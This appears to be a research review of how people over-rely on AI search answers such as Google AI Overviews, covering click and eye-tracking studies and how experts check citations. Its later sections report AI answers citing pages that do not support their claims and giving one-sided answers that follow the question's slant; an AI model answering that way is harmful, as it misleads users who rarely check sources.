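# Over-reliance on AI answers when people look things up: how topic familiarity and controversy affect source checking

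## What counts as relying too much on an AI answer

Over-reliance on an AI answer means accepting a language model's answer to a question when that answer is wrong or misleading. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace this concern to earlier research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse (relying on a machine too much) from disuse (relying on it too little).

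Search has since made it an everyday matter. Someone who types a question into Google may see an AI Overview above the ordinary links. A language model writes this answer from web pages and links to some of them. More than two billion people see these Overviews, according to a Google figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Few readers open the links. How well they know the topic and whether it divides the public might change that.

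### How an AI answer is made

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process for producing an AI answer. A retrieval system, which may be an ordinary search engine, uses the user's query to collect pages likely to hold the answer. The system puts the query and the retrieved text into one prompt, and a language model writes a self-contained answer with citations, each linking a statement to the page that should support it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google adds a step called query fan-out, in which the model runs related searches of its own. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, it might also look up the best herbicides, weeding without chemicals and how to prevent weeds.

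A conventional search engine makes some choices for its users by ranking the links, but they still decide which pages to open, whom to trust and what to make of pages that disagree. An AI system makes most of those choices before the reader sees the answer. Xu and colleagues describe an Overview that called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director, although one of the cited pages dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. A reader with both pages open might have noticed the discrepancy, but the sentence in the Overview gave only the 2024 date.

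This does not make the answer worse than the links. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 Overviews in March and April 2026, with a median of eight citations each. The sources behind the answers were rather good on average: among websites with a credibility score (0 to 1), the cited ones averaged 0.73 and those in the ordinary first-page results 0.61.

The answers matched their sources less well. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had another language model compare each with the cited pages. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support, though unsupported claims are not necessarily false. One Overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS, which leaves open whether AXS sells them. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although the cited source explained that the spacecraft would loop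 around the Moon without entering orbit. Claims that the cited sources contradicted, together with claims on which the cited pages conflicted, made up 4.1% of all claims.

Google warns on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

### Accepting and rejecting

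Four things can happen when a person meets an answer that is either right or wrong:

| | The reader accepts it | The reader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table describes what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling, which separates it from trust. A person may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because they have no time to look further.

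*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A correct outcome is not enough on its own. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having judged anything. Over-reliance can be seen only in how people respond to the wrong answers, and this person accepts 100% of those.

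A more precise method asks people for their own answer, shows them the AI's, then lets them revise. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2023. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

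*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports such figures from a question-answering game in which teams could consult two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that one error was twice as common as the other. They also varied with the situation. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

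It is unclear how well this carries over to looking things up. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide for themselves before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the related assumption that the person has a good enough model of the matter to make a prediction. People often search because they have no such prediction. An experimenter can make them guess first, but committing to a guess may change how they read the answer.

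The word "answer" is also a problem because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion. The Overviews in the collection by Xu and colleagues held about 13 claims each, and a reader may accept some and doubt others. A question like whether zoos should exist has no right answer to put in the table. On such questions, over-reliance has to mean something narrower, such as believing a false claim within the answer or mistaking one side's case for the whole argument.

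### What clicks, time and agreement can show

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what readers click but not whether they accept an answer, and a missing click does not by itself show credulity. A person who reads a correct opening time on the results page and closes the window has made no mistake. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this good abandonment, because the results page met the need without a click. Other people leave because the answer looked useless or because something interrupted them. *Leaving So Soon*, a study of why people abandon searches, found that one in five abandoned searches had nothing to do with satisfaction.

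In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured the mismatch between clicks and success. Trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions and labelled 6,904 queries as successful or not. They found that 53.2% of queries without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of those with a click had failed. The team deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these rates don't apply to search in general. A more important limitation is that the judges inferred success from behaviour, so they would presumably have counted a query as successful if the user believed a false answer and left satisfied.

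A click is also weak evidence that someone checked an answer. People open a cited page to buy something, to see the pictures or to read more on a point they already believe. Even when they do mean to check, what a study records as a check may involve little reading. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions, and it replied with no citations, one or five. Some participants got real citations and others got random ones taken from someone else's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.77%. A check meant inspecting the citation with the mouse, and hovering over its number was enough to show the page's address, so participants could be counted as checking an answer without reading the cited page.

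In the same data, checking was associated with lower trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues expected this because they theorized that people check what they doubt. Checking could also have lowered trust, since a participant who inspected a random citation had good reason to trust the answer less.

Time spent on a page is as ambiguous as clicks. A long stay on a results page may mean that the person is reading carefully or is lost, and Hwang and colleagues interpret it only alongside scrolling and rewording of the query. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to count every page a person opened, which at least picks up checks that bypass the answer's own links. Agreement with wrong answers is the measure closest to the definition, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong, and in practice that usually means an experimenter planted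 them. Browsing logs cover real searches but seldom record whether the answer was true.

### What "familiar" and "controversial" mean

Most studies measure topic familiarity by asking people to rate it. These ratings capture how well people think they know a subject, which may not match what a test would show. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) measured both separately. Before any searching, 22 people answered four yes-or-no health questions and rated their familiarity and confidence. On whether antioxidants help female subfertility, average familiarity was 1.3 out of 7, yet 64% answered correctly. Participants had two options and almost no confidence, so they seem to have been guessing, which means a quick test can also mislead about what people know.

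The participants then searched, with web search and an older chatbot side by side. On the antioxidant question, the share of right answers fell to 36%, while average confidence rose from 1.4 to 5.0. On whether traction helps low back pain, the share fell from 59% to 14%, and confidence rose again. On the other two questions, nearly everyone ended up right, and confidence also rose. The sample is small, and most people used both tools on the two hard questions, so the drop in right answers can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Still, a person who feels well informed after a search may have started out unfamiliar with the topic and ended up with the wrong answer.

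"Controversial" is the more ambiguous term, and "polarisation" is even more ambiguous because it can refer to at least three things: public division over a topic, a particular user's strong view on it, or whether a particular question or answer agrees with that view. These can easily occur separately. Many people have no opinion on a question that divides the country, and some have strong views on topics that don't, such as when to prune a pear tree.

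Venkit and colleagues show how to separate public controversy about a topic from a reader's own view of it. They chose publicly controversial topics by taking socially and politically charged statements from ProCon, a debate website. Each participant rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers then wrote questions for or against the participant's position. Somebody who agreed that zoos should exist might have to search for why zoos should exist (an attitude-consistent question) or why they should not. The answer's position is a separate matter, because a question worded to favour zoos can still return an answer that criticises them. Researchers who record only whether a topic is controversial cannot tell whether a reader distrusts the answer or dislikes it.

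### Which answers people check

Suppose a reader gets 100 AI answers, 10 of them wrong, and is willing to check 8. Suppose also that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. If the reader picks the 8 at random, the checks catch 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 errors on average, and about 42% of the time they catch none. If the reader can partly tell which answers are likely to be wrong, so that the 8 include half of the wrong ones, the checks catch 5 errors. A reader choosing at random would have to check 50 answers to catch that many on average.

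These numbers are hypothetical, and real checks sometimes miss errors. If a check found the error only half the time, the two figures would drop to 0.4 and 2.5, but the ratio between the two readers would stay the same. A checking rate alone, such as the 9.77% that Ding and colleagues recorded, therefore doesn't show how many errors got through.

Familiarity with a topic could make people check fewer answers and also make them better at choosing which ones to check. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. A knowledgeable reader who checks 4 answers, 3 of them wrong, catches more errors than a newcomer who checks 20 at random and catches 2 on average. A reader who only feels knowledgeable may check 4 at random and catch an average of 0.4. A real expert may reject a wrong answer from memory without opening a source, which looks the same in a click log as accepting it.

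A disputed topic may prompt readers to scrutinize answers in general, or only the answers they dislike. If half of the same 100 answers agree with the reader's opinions, and each half contains 5 errors, then checking 50 answers at random would leave an average of 5 errors, 2.5 in each half. Checking all 50 unwelcome answers would also leave 5 errors, but they would all be in answers that agree with the reader's opinions, giving the reader a more one-sided picture of the world.

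That kind of damage motivates the broader idea of epistemic health, which is how well people, individually and collectively, form accurate beliefs, hold them with appropriate confidence and respond to opposing evidence. The idea rests on a view of what search is for. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* says people come "to find a range of perspectives and to explore the open web". Lindemann, cited by Venkit and colleagues, argues that answer systems work against this by condensing a search into one authoritative reply, cut off from its context, and calls the result "sealed knowledge". Ibrahim and colleagues add that if many people rely on similar AI output, they may drift towards the same ideas and phrasings.

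Over-reliance is one way a group's epistemic health can fail, but not the only one. For example, everyone in a town could read the same accurate summary of the arguments for zoos and accept no false claims, yet never see the arguments against zoos.

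## How AI summaries change clicking on Google

Checking an AI answer against its sources takes at least one click, and two studies found that people open far fewer pages when an AI Overview appears. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, examined what 900 people did after their Google searches in March 2025. In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who study digital platforms, ran an experiment hiding Overviews from randomly chosen users.

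### What 900 people did next

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of US adults who agreed to install tracking software. They belonged to a panel that the survey firm Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so they were probably closer to the general population than online volunteers would be. A later paper by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, presents the same data in more detail. Over one month, the panel visited Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 distinct queries, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

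| What the person did next | Overview on the page | No Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the links. Even on pages without an Overview, people did not click a link in most visits.

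The tracking software recorded the addresses people visited but not what was on the results page. To reconstruct the pages, the researchers ran every search again in April and counted a click whenever the next address the person visited matched a link on the April page. But Google's results change from week to week, so if a link that someone clicked in March had gone by April, the researchers counted the visit as leaving Google for a different site. They also classified searches by whether the April page, rather than the March page, had an Overview.

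If these errors were equally common on both kinds of page, they would make clicking look rarer than it was but would not create a gap between the two. However, they may have been more common on pages with an Overview. Google is more likely to show an Overview for a question about back pain than for the name of a bank, and the results for the question might change, while the top result for the bank hardly ever does.

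The 1% figure is small even allowing for errors in both directions. Pew collected only the first three links cited in each Overview, because a desktop screen showed only those without a further click. It therefore did not count a person who opened the fifth source as having clicked a citation. Pew also overcounted by crediting the Overview with clicks on links that appeared both there and among the ordinary results.

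"Ended the browsing session" means only that the person left the browser for five seconds or more, for any reason.

### Habit and the Overview

The searches that produced Overviews were already different from those that didn't. Only 8% of one- or two-word queries produced one, compared with 53% of queries of ten words or more and 60% of queries that began with a word like "who" or "why". Someone who types the name of a shop wants its website and will click whatever else is on the page, while someone who asks when the clocks change may never have meant to click.

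To allow for some of this, Chapekis and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. Its fixed effects, which the model assumes are the same for everybody, were whether an Overview appeared, how many words the query had, whether the query began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. Its random effect was a separate number for each panellist, representing how readily that person clicks in general. Without the random effect, a few people who search constantly and rarely click could distort the comparison.

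The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking. For a plain keyword query, with no question word and no verb, the estimates give:

- **No Overview:** log-odds = −2.7213 − 0.0095 × words + person
- **Overview:** log-odds = −2.7213 − 0.0095 × words − 0.6805 + 0.0194 × words + person

For a typical panellist, "person" is zero, so a five-word query without an Overview has log-odds of −2.7213 − 0.0475 = −2.7688. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) converts log-odds *x* into a chance, which here is 5.9%. With an Overview, the log-odds fall by 0.6805 and rise by 5 × 0.0194 = 0.097, which gives −3.3523, or 3.4%.

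The panellists' own numbers had a standard deviation of 1.614. Adding or subtracting that amount shows how the same query works out for different people:

| Panellist | No Overview | Overview |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less inclined to click | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Typical | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation more inclined to click | 24% | 15% |

Individual clicking habits matter more than the summary. For this query, an Overview is associated with 44% lower odds of a click. Panellists one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click have five times the odds of a typical panellist. When they see an Overview, they are still about two and a half times as likely to open a result as a typical panellist who doesn't see one.

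Differences between people also help explain why 5.9% is so far below the 15% in Pew's headline figures. The 5.9% is for the median panellist, and a minority of people who click often pull the average well above that.

The 1.614 reflects more than habit, though, because it covers every lasting difference between panellists that the model leaves out. A person who mostly uses Google to reach sites they already know will seem more inclined to click, and so will a person who distrusts summaries. Someone who knows a lot about the things they look up might seem either more or less inclined to click.

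The association was also weaker for longer queries. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the same arithmetic gives a typical panellist a 5.1% chance of clicking without an Overview and 4.0% with one. Two of the adjustments used in this calculation are statistically weak, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Google rejected Pew's findings. A spokesperson told MediaPost, a trade publication, that the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed query-set" and did not represent search traffic. The complaint about queries is partly valid for any comparison of this kind. The study's model adjusts for the form of a query but not for what the person wanted, and Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that Overviews caused the drop.

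### Hiding the Overview at random

An experiment can deal with this problem by randomly assigning who sees the Overview. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their main browser, on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks and could change the results page.

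The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, it left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed every Overview and moved the links up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. Each person took part for two weeks. Recruitment began on 7 January 2026, and data collection ended on 10 February.

The extension detected an Overview before hiding it, so the researchers could compare the two main groups on just the searches for which Google offered one. As a check on the method, they also compared searches for which Google offered no Overview. Both groups saw the same kind of page on those, and their clicking did not differ measurably. More than 95% of people in the two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so probably few clicked more because they knew what the study was about.

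Agarwal and Sen posted a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June, which is why both 38% and 39.8% are cited as the headline figure. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the revision in detail. Except in the first row, the figures below are for searches where Google offered an Overview.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| All searches analysed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
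| Clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

The groups were the same size in both versions, but the revision includes about 2,000 fewer searches, and the averages changed slightly. The later figure is the one to use. "Clicks" here means clicks on unpaid links to outside websites. A search with none of these counts as zero-click, even if the person opened an advertisement. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably.

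Both percentages are relative to the group whose Overviews were hidden. With the rounded June figures, showing the Overview lowered clicks by (0.62 − 0.37) / 0.62, or about 40%. Relative to the group whose Overviews were shown, hiding the Overview raised clicks by 0.25 / 0.37, or about 68%. These two figures describe the same result, and an article that quotes them side by side would make them look like separate findings.

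The 39.8% applies only to searches where Google offered an Overview, which were about 41% of the total. Across all searches in the April draft, people who could see Overviews made 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people who could not.

The effect also held when the researchers swapped the two groups after the first two weeks. About 60% of participants kept the extension installed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people who now saw Overviews clicked less than before, and people who no longer saw them clicked more.

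With an Overview on the page, 27% of searches in the experiment led to an outside website, much more than in the Pew data, where people clicked a result or a cited source in about 9% of visits. This is probably partly because the extension recorded clicks directly, while Pew had to match addresses to pages collected weeks later. Agarwal and Sen also excluded people who did little browsing and studied only desktop use. The share of searches with a click fell from 46% to 27% in the experiment, a 41% drop, and Pew's rate of clicks on results was 47% lower with an Overview (8%) than without one (15%). These relative differences are similar even though the experiment, unlike Pew's comparison, was not open to the objection that Overviews appear on searches that need fewer clicks anyway.

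People in the group with hidden Overviews had no AI answer to check, and they opened pages to find the information in the first place. The Overviews therefore replaced ordinary reading, and the comparison doesn't show that they stopped people from checking AI answers. A more relevant figure for checking is that people opened no outside page from the results in 73% of the searches that showed an Overview.

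When people did click, they seldom chose the sources cited in the AI answer. In an article on the revised results, Agarwal and Sen wrote that citations received about 8% of all clicks. Sen said in an interview that this was higher than Pew's figure, but Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, not clicks. Cited sources received about one in nine of the clicks Pew recorded on pages with Overviews, so the two studies may not differ much.

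### Where the effect was largest

The revision sorted searches by purpose. Informational searches, in which people want to learn something, made up 71% of the total, and hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search that would have had one. PPC Land reports no measurable effect on navigational searches, in which people want a particular website, or transactional searches, in which they want to do something such as buy a product.

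That absence of an effect is weak evidence. Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches but only 15% of navigational and 6% of transactional ones. Transactional searches were about 12% of the total, so only around 500 of the 68,089 searches would have been transactional and shown an Overview, and these were split between two groups. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

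Nearly the whole effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. In the April draft, hiding a top-of-page Overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). Google decides where each Overview goes, and it may put them lower on searches where people would have clicked anyway, so moving Overviews down the page might not restore the clicks.

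Overviews reduced clicks by 0.32 per search among people older than the median age of 37 and by 0.18 among the rest. When Overviews were visible, people who had described themselves as comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than people who had not. When Overviews were hidden, the gap was about 0.01, so the comfortable users clicked less when there was an AI answer to read, not in general. The pattern was similar for trust in AI-generated information, but the difference in the Overviews' effect between people with more and less trust was small enough to be due to chance.

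At the end of the study, people in the two main groups gave practically identical average ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal pointed out in an interview with Seufert, for *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people gave these ratings after two weeks, by which time they might have forgotten a small convenience. The ratings were sensitive enough to show a large change, since satisfaction was more than a point lower in the AI Mode group, which also made the fewest clicks. Many people had left that group by then, so its results are only a rough guide.

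Satisfaction is a limited measure of over-reliance because people can be satisfied with a false answer. The experiment did not record whether the answers were right or what people believed afterwards.

### Google's claim about better clicks

Google has argued that the number of clicks is the wrong measure. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. On this view, an Overview deals with quick questions, and the people who still click want to read. Reid gave no figures for total clicks or quality clicks.

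The revised experiment tested the claim about click quality. If Overviews mostly removed worthless visits, the remaining clicks should have been better on average than those of people who saw no Overviews. Search Engine Journal reports no significant difference between the groups on three measures. About four in ten same-tab clicks ended with a return to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further action, and time spent on the site was about the same.

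With Overviews hidden, people made 0.62 clicks per search, and 18% of those, or 0.11 per search, were very short visits. Showing Overviews reduced clicks by 0.25 per search. Even if Overviews had prevented every very short visit, more than half of the lost clicks would have been longer visits. They did not prevent them all, since very short visits made up the same share of clicks in both groups.

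Reid's claim about total clicks is harder to test from outside Google. Total clicks can stay level while clicks per search fall if people search more, and Reid maintains that they do. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. In the April draft, the group with Overviews averaged about 98 searches over two weeks, and the group without them averaged 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. Overviews could therefore have increased searching by a fifth or more, or reduced it somewhat. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people gradually start asking Google new kinds of questions.

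The two sides may be partly measuring different things. Sen acknowledged in the interview with Seufert that Google might have its own measure or be looking at particular groups of users, and the extension could not track whether people went on to buy anything. But Reid's definition, that users don't quickly click back, is close to what the experiment measured, and by that definition the evidence is against the claim.

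A quick return to the results is also a questionable sign of a low-quality click when people are checking sources. Someone who opens a page to confirm a date, finds it and goes back to look at a second source has checked the answer well, but the first click could be low quality by Google's definition.

### Where people look

Click counts don't include people who read the ordinary results without opening any. Each result shows a short extract from the page, and someone might compare an Overview with three of those extracts and be satisfied. Eye-tracking can detect this.

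In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory complete ten search tasks each, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. For each task, the researchers supplied the query and a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview at the top. Participants could open results and take as long as they liked.

On average, participants spent 27.3 seconds looking at the Overview and 14.8 seconds at the ten links below it, although the links took up 2.7 times the space and contained 2.8 times as many words. They viewed the Overview for 170 milliseconds per word and the first link for about 100. The first link received 9% of viewing time, compared with 31% in a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues that showed only ordinary results. The two experiments used different pages and people, however.

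Still, people looked at the links for 14.8 seconds, which is long enough to read a few extracts. The time they spent on the links seemed to depend on the task. When they had to recall a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the Overview and 13.5 on the links. When they had to understand something, the times were closer, at 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

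Of the 33 participants who wrote comments, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the Overview, and the rest were undecided. Eight said that AI summaries need checking. A few objected that the AI cited no sources, but the researchers had removed the citation links because they did not work with the eye-tracking equipment. The study therefore cannot show whether people look at citations. It also cannot show that Overviews took attention away from the links, because it had no pages without an Overview for comparison.

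### Laboratory studies that found no change

A team at HEC Montréal, a Canadian business school, did make that comparison. *Google's AI-generated search feature hasn't yet changed how users interact* (johansen.se's copy), an article by members of the team, reports that Overviews had no significant effect on how often people clicked the results or on how relevant, useful and satisfying they found them. The article appeared by March 2025, when Stuff (2025) republished it. A 2025 eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues, possibly the same experiment, found that Overviews drew more attention but left click-through rates unchanged.

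Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, found no significant change in clicking either. They added AI summaries to a search engine for social science publications and datasets, and 30 people used it both with and without them. Participants clicked slightly less when a summary was available, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full.

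These results contradict the field experiment less than they might seem to. People who use an academic search engine are looking for the documents themselves, and a summary of five datasets can't replace the data. In a laboratory, people also know someone is recording them and have nothing else to do, which may make them more thorough than they would be at home.

Sample size also matters. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan they registered publicly before the field experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) estimated that they would need about 125 people per group to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicking. A study that shows each person both versions can use fewer people, but one with 30 people doing a handful of tasks could still miss a considerable effect. The field experiment therefore gives better evidence about ordinary Google searches.

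### What the data hold on familiarity and controversy

Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen measured how much people knew about the topics they searched for. Pew had queries and web addresses but no ratings of familiarity. Agarwal and Sen asked about trust in AI and comfort with it, and their registered plan listed comparisons by type of query, position of the Overview, trust, earlier browsing, age and gender. A researcher using either dataset could not tell a doctor from a patient looking up the same drug, except perhaps by their general habits.

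In one of the laboratory studies, Allawati and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with each topic before the task. Familiarity was almost unrelated to how long people spent viewing the Overview (the correlation, calculated within each person, was 0.06 and not significant) or the ordinary links (−0.01). Familiarity was associated with slightly wider pupils and longer eye movements on the Overview, but the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.13), and it isn't clear what they mean for how carefully people read.

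There is even less evidence on controversy. Neither of the two main studies separates disputed questions from the rest. Pew classified queries by their length and grammar, so "should zoos exist" and "should tomatoes ripen indoors" would fall into the same class. In the field experiment, both would be informational searches. The 0.26 extra clicks per informational search is therefore an average over all such questions, most of them presumably undisputed. It also depends on how often Google shows an Overview for disputed questions. Clicking on disputed topics could differ considerably from the average without either study detecting it. Allawati and colleagues excluded politics, health and medicine to spare participants discomfort.

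## How experts check AI answers, and what changes on debate questions

In a much smaller study, *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with doctoral-level training use generative search and Google to look up questions, some from their own fields and others from public debates. The earlier example about zoos comes from the study's 2024 preprint, by Venkit and colleagues, which also contains an audit that the published version leaves out.

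### The sessions

Most participants were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, in fields from medicine to transport engineering. Before the video call, each listed three or four technical questions from their own field. A typical question was which models matter most in computational hydrology. For 40 minutes, participants put such questions to an AI system and to Google, thinking aloud as they read. They usually spent five to ten minutes on each.

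Participants spent another 40 minutes on debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The researchers worded each question for or against an opinion the participant had just stated. Seven participants used Perplexity, seven used Bing Copilot and seven used YouChat. The preprint gives August 2024 as the date of these systems, while the published version gives October 2024.

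The researchers counted how many sources participants hovered over with the mouse and how many they clicked. These are the averages:

| | Sources displayed | Sources cited in the answer | Hovered over | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.00 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 4.46 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| YouChat | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Google | not reported | not applicable | 11.81 | 3.80 |

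With an AI answer, these experts hovered over about two sources and opened one, while on Google they hovered over nearly twelve and opened almost four.

As in the experiment that hid AI Overviews, most of the clicks on Google's links were not checks, but some may have been. In the preprint, Venkit and colleagues describe participants trying the AI system and then Google. All 21 complained that the AI answers lacked detail, so they often went to Google for more. A participant who used Google to check what the AI had just told them would have raised the Google count but not the AI count.

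### How much the shorter list explains

The AI systems displayed 4.31 sources on average, while a page of Google results normally has about ten links. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues think the short lists probably explain why participants looked at so few sources. The size of this effect depends on how people decide which sources to open.

If people open a fixed share of the links they see, the AI systems' shorter source lists would account for nearly four-fifths of the gap in clicks between Google and those systems. On Google, participants made 3.8 clicks out of ten links, or 38%. The same share of the AI systems' 4.31 sources would be 1.6 clicks, but participants made about 1.0.

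If people open pages until they have read enough, the length of the source list would explain very little, because most of these AI answers listed enough pages for someone who wanted to read four. The experts would have stopped at one source because the answer had already given them most of what they wanted, or because they trusted it.

The comparison of the three AI systems is inconclusive. Copilot displayed more sources than YouChat and got fewer clicks, but with seven people per system, that difference could easily be due to chance.

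A later experiment, He and Liu's *Seeing to Think?* (2026), offered people many more sources. It had 372 members of the US public write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot. Each person saw about 26 citations over roughly five exchanges and had to cite at least four sources. On average, they opened sources 1.2 to 4.5 times, depending on the page layout, or for 5% to 17% of the citations. At the 38% rate, they would have opened about ten. The task was different and the participants were not experts, but the result is evidence against the assumption that people open a fixed share of sources. It suggests that people open few sources mainly because they already have an answer.

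AI answers still tend to offer fewer links than a page of search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports fewer than ten distinct links in 80% of AI answers, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports averages of one to eight citations, depending on the platform.

The hover figures are harder to interpret than the click figures. Links fill most of a Google page, so the pointer crosses them as people scroll, while hovering over a small citation number usually takes a deliberate movement. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), an earlier experiment with 394 people, varied only how the page presented its sources. Average hovers over the boxes describing each source ranged from 3.8 to 26.7 per person, while clicks stayed between 0.32 and 0.85. So layout alone could produce a gap as large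 as the one between two hovers and twelve.

### Questions against the participant's own view

On the debate questions, participants checked much more when the question went against their opinion:

| Average per question | Attitude-consistent question | Question against the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Citations hovered over | 1.08 | 2.95 |
| Citations clicked | 0.48 | 1.72 |

The text of both versions of the paper swaps two of these numbers, giving 1.72 for hovering and 2.95 for clicking. The table must be right, since a person has to hover over a link before clicking it.

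Participants opened 3.6 times as many sources when the question opposed their view. When the question matched their view, the median number of clicks was zero, so they opened no sources at least half the time.

Suppose an answer cites three sources, about the average here, and misrepresents one of them. If clicks fall evenly across the three, the reader has a 16% chance of opening the misrepresented source when the question suits their view (0.48 / 3) and a 57% chance when it doesn't (1.72 / 3), so they would miss errors on their own side far more often.

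The obvious explanation is suspicion. The AI answers usually sided with the question, so when a question went against someone's view, the answer tended to as well, and people may have opened the sources to look for flaws in it. But they may also have been curious. A supporter of zoos has probably heard the case for them many times and may want to read more about the case against them because it is new, even without doubting the answer. The difference would then be partly due to familiarity. The data can't separate the two explanations because the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with each statement, not how much they knew about it.

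Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give no matching figures for Google, so it's unclear whether AI answers make people more selective in their checking or whether people treat ordinary search results the same way. Participants also didn't choose how to word the questions. If people mostly word their own questions to favour their own view, they will mostly ask the kind these experts checked least.

### What the experts noticed

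All 21 participants came across misattributed citations, where the cited page did not support the statement. One participant, who worked in healthcare, recognised a statement as true but could not find it in the source. A novice who opened the same page could have spotted the mismatch, but would not have known whether the statement was false or only miscited.

Some problems were visible only to someone who knew the field. One participant asked a question that combined three elements, knowing that no published paper had yet done so, but the system answered anyway. A climate scientist noticed that the system had listed a fairly reliable article but had not used it.

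Other problems took careful reading more than expertise to notice. Nineteen participants said that answers to charged questions gave only one side, and 19 said that the systems picked out whatever suited the question. One of them opened a source that contained arguments for both sides and found that the answer had used only those for one side. Twelve noticed that differently numbered citations led to the same or nearly the same content, so a list of four or five sources could overstate an answer's independent support.

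Sixteen participants objected to the AI's confident tone, but it still persuaded some of them. One felt convinced before looking at the source, which turned out to be poor. Another, a researcher in human-computer interaction, admitted to seeing a citation and assuming it was valid, saying "I don't verify it."

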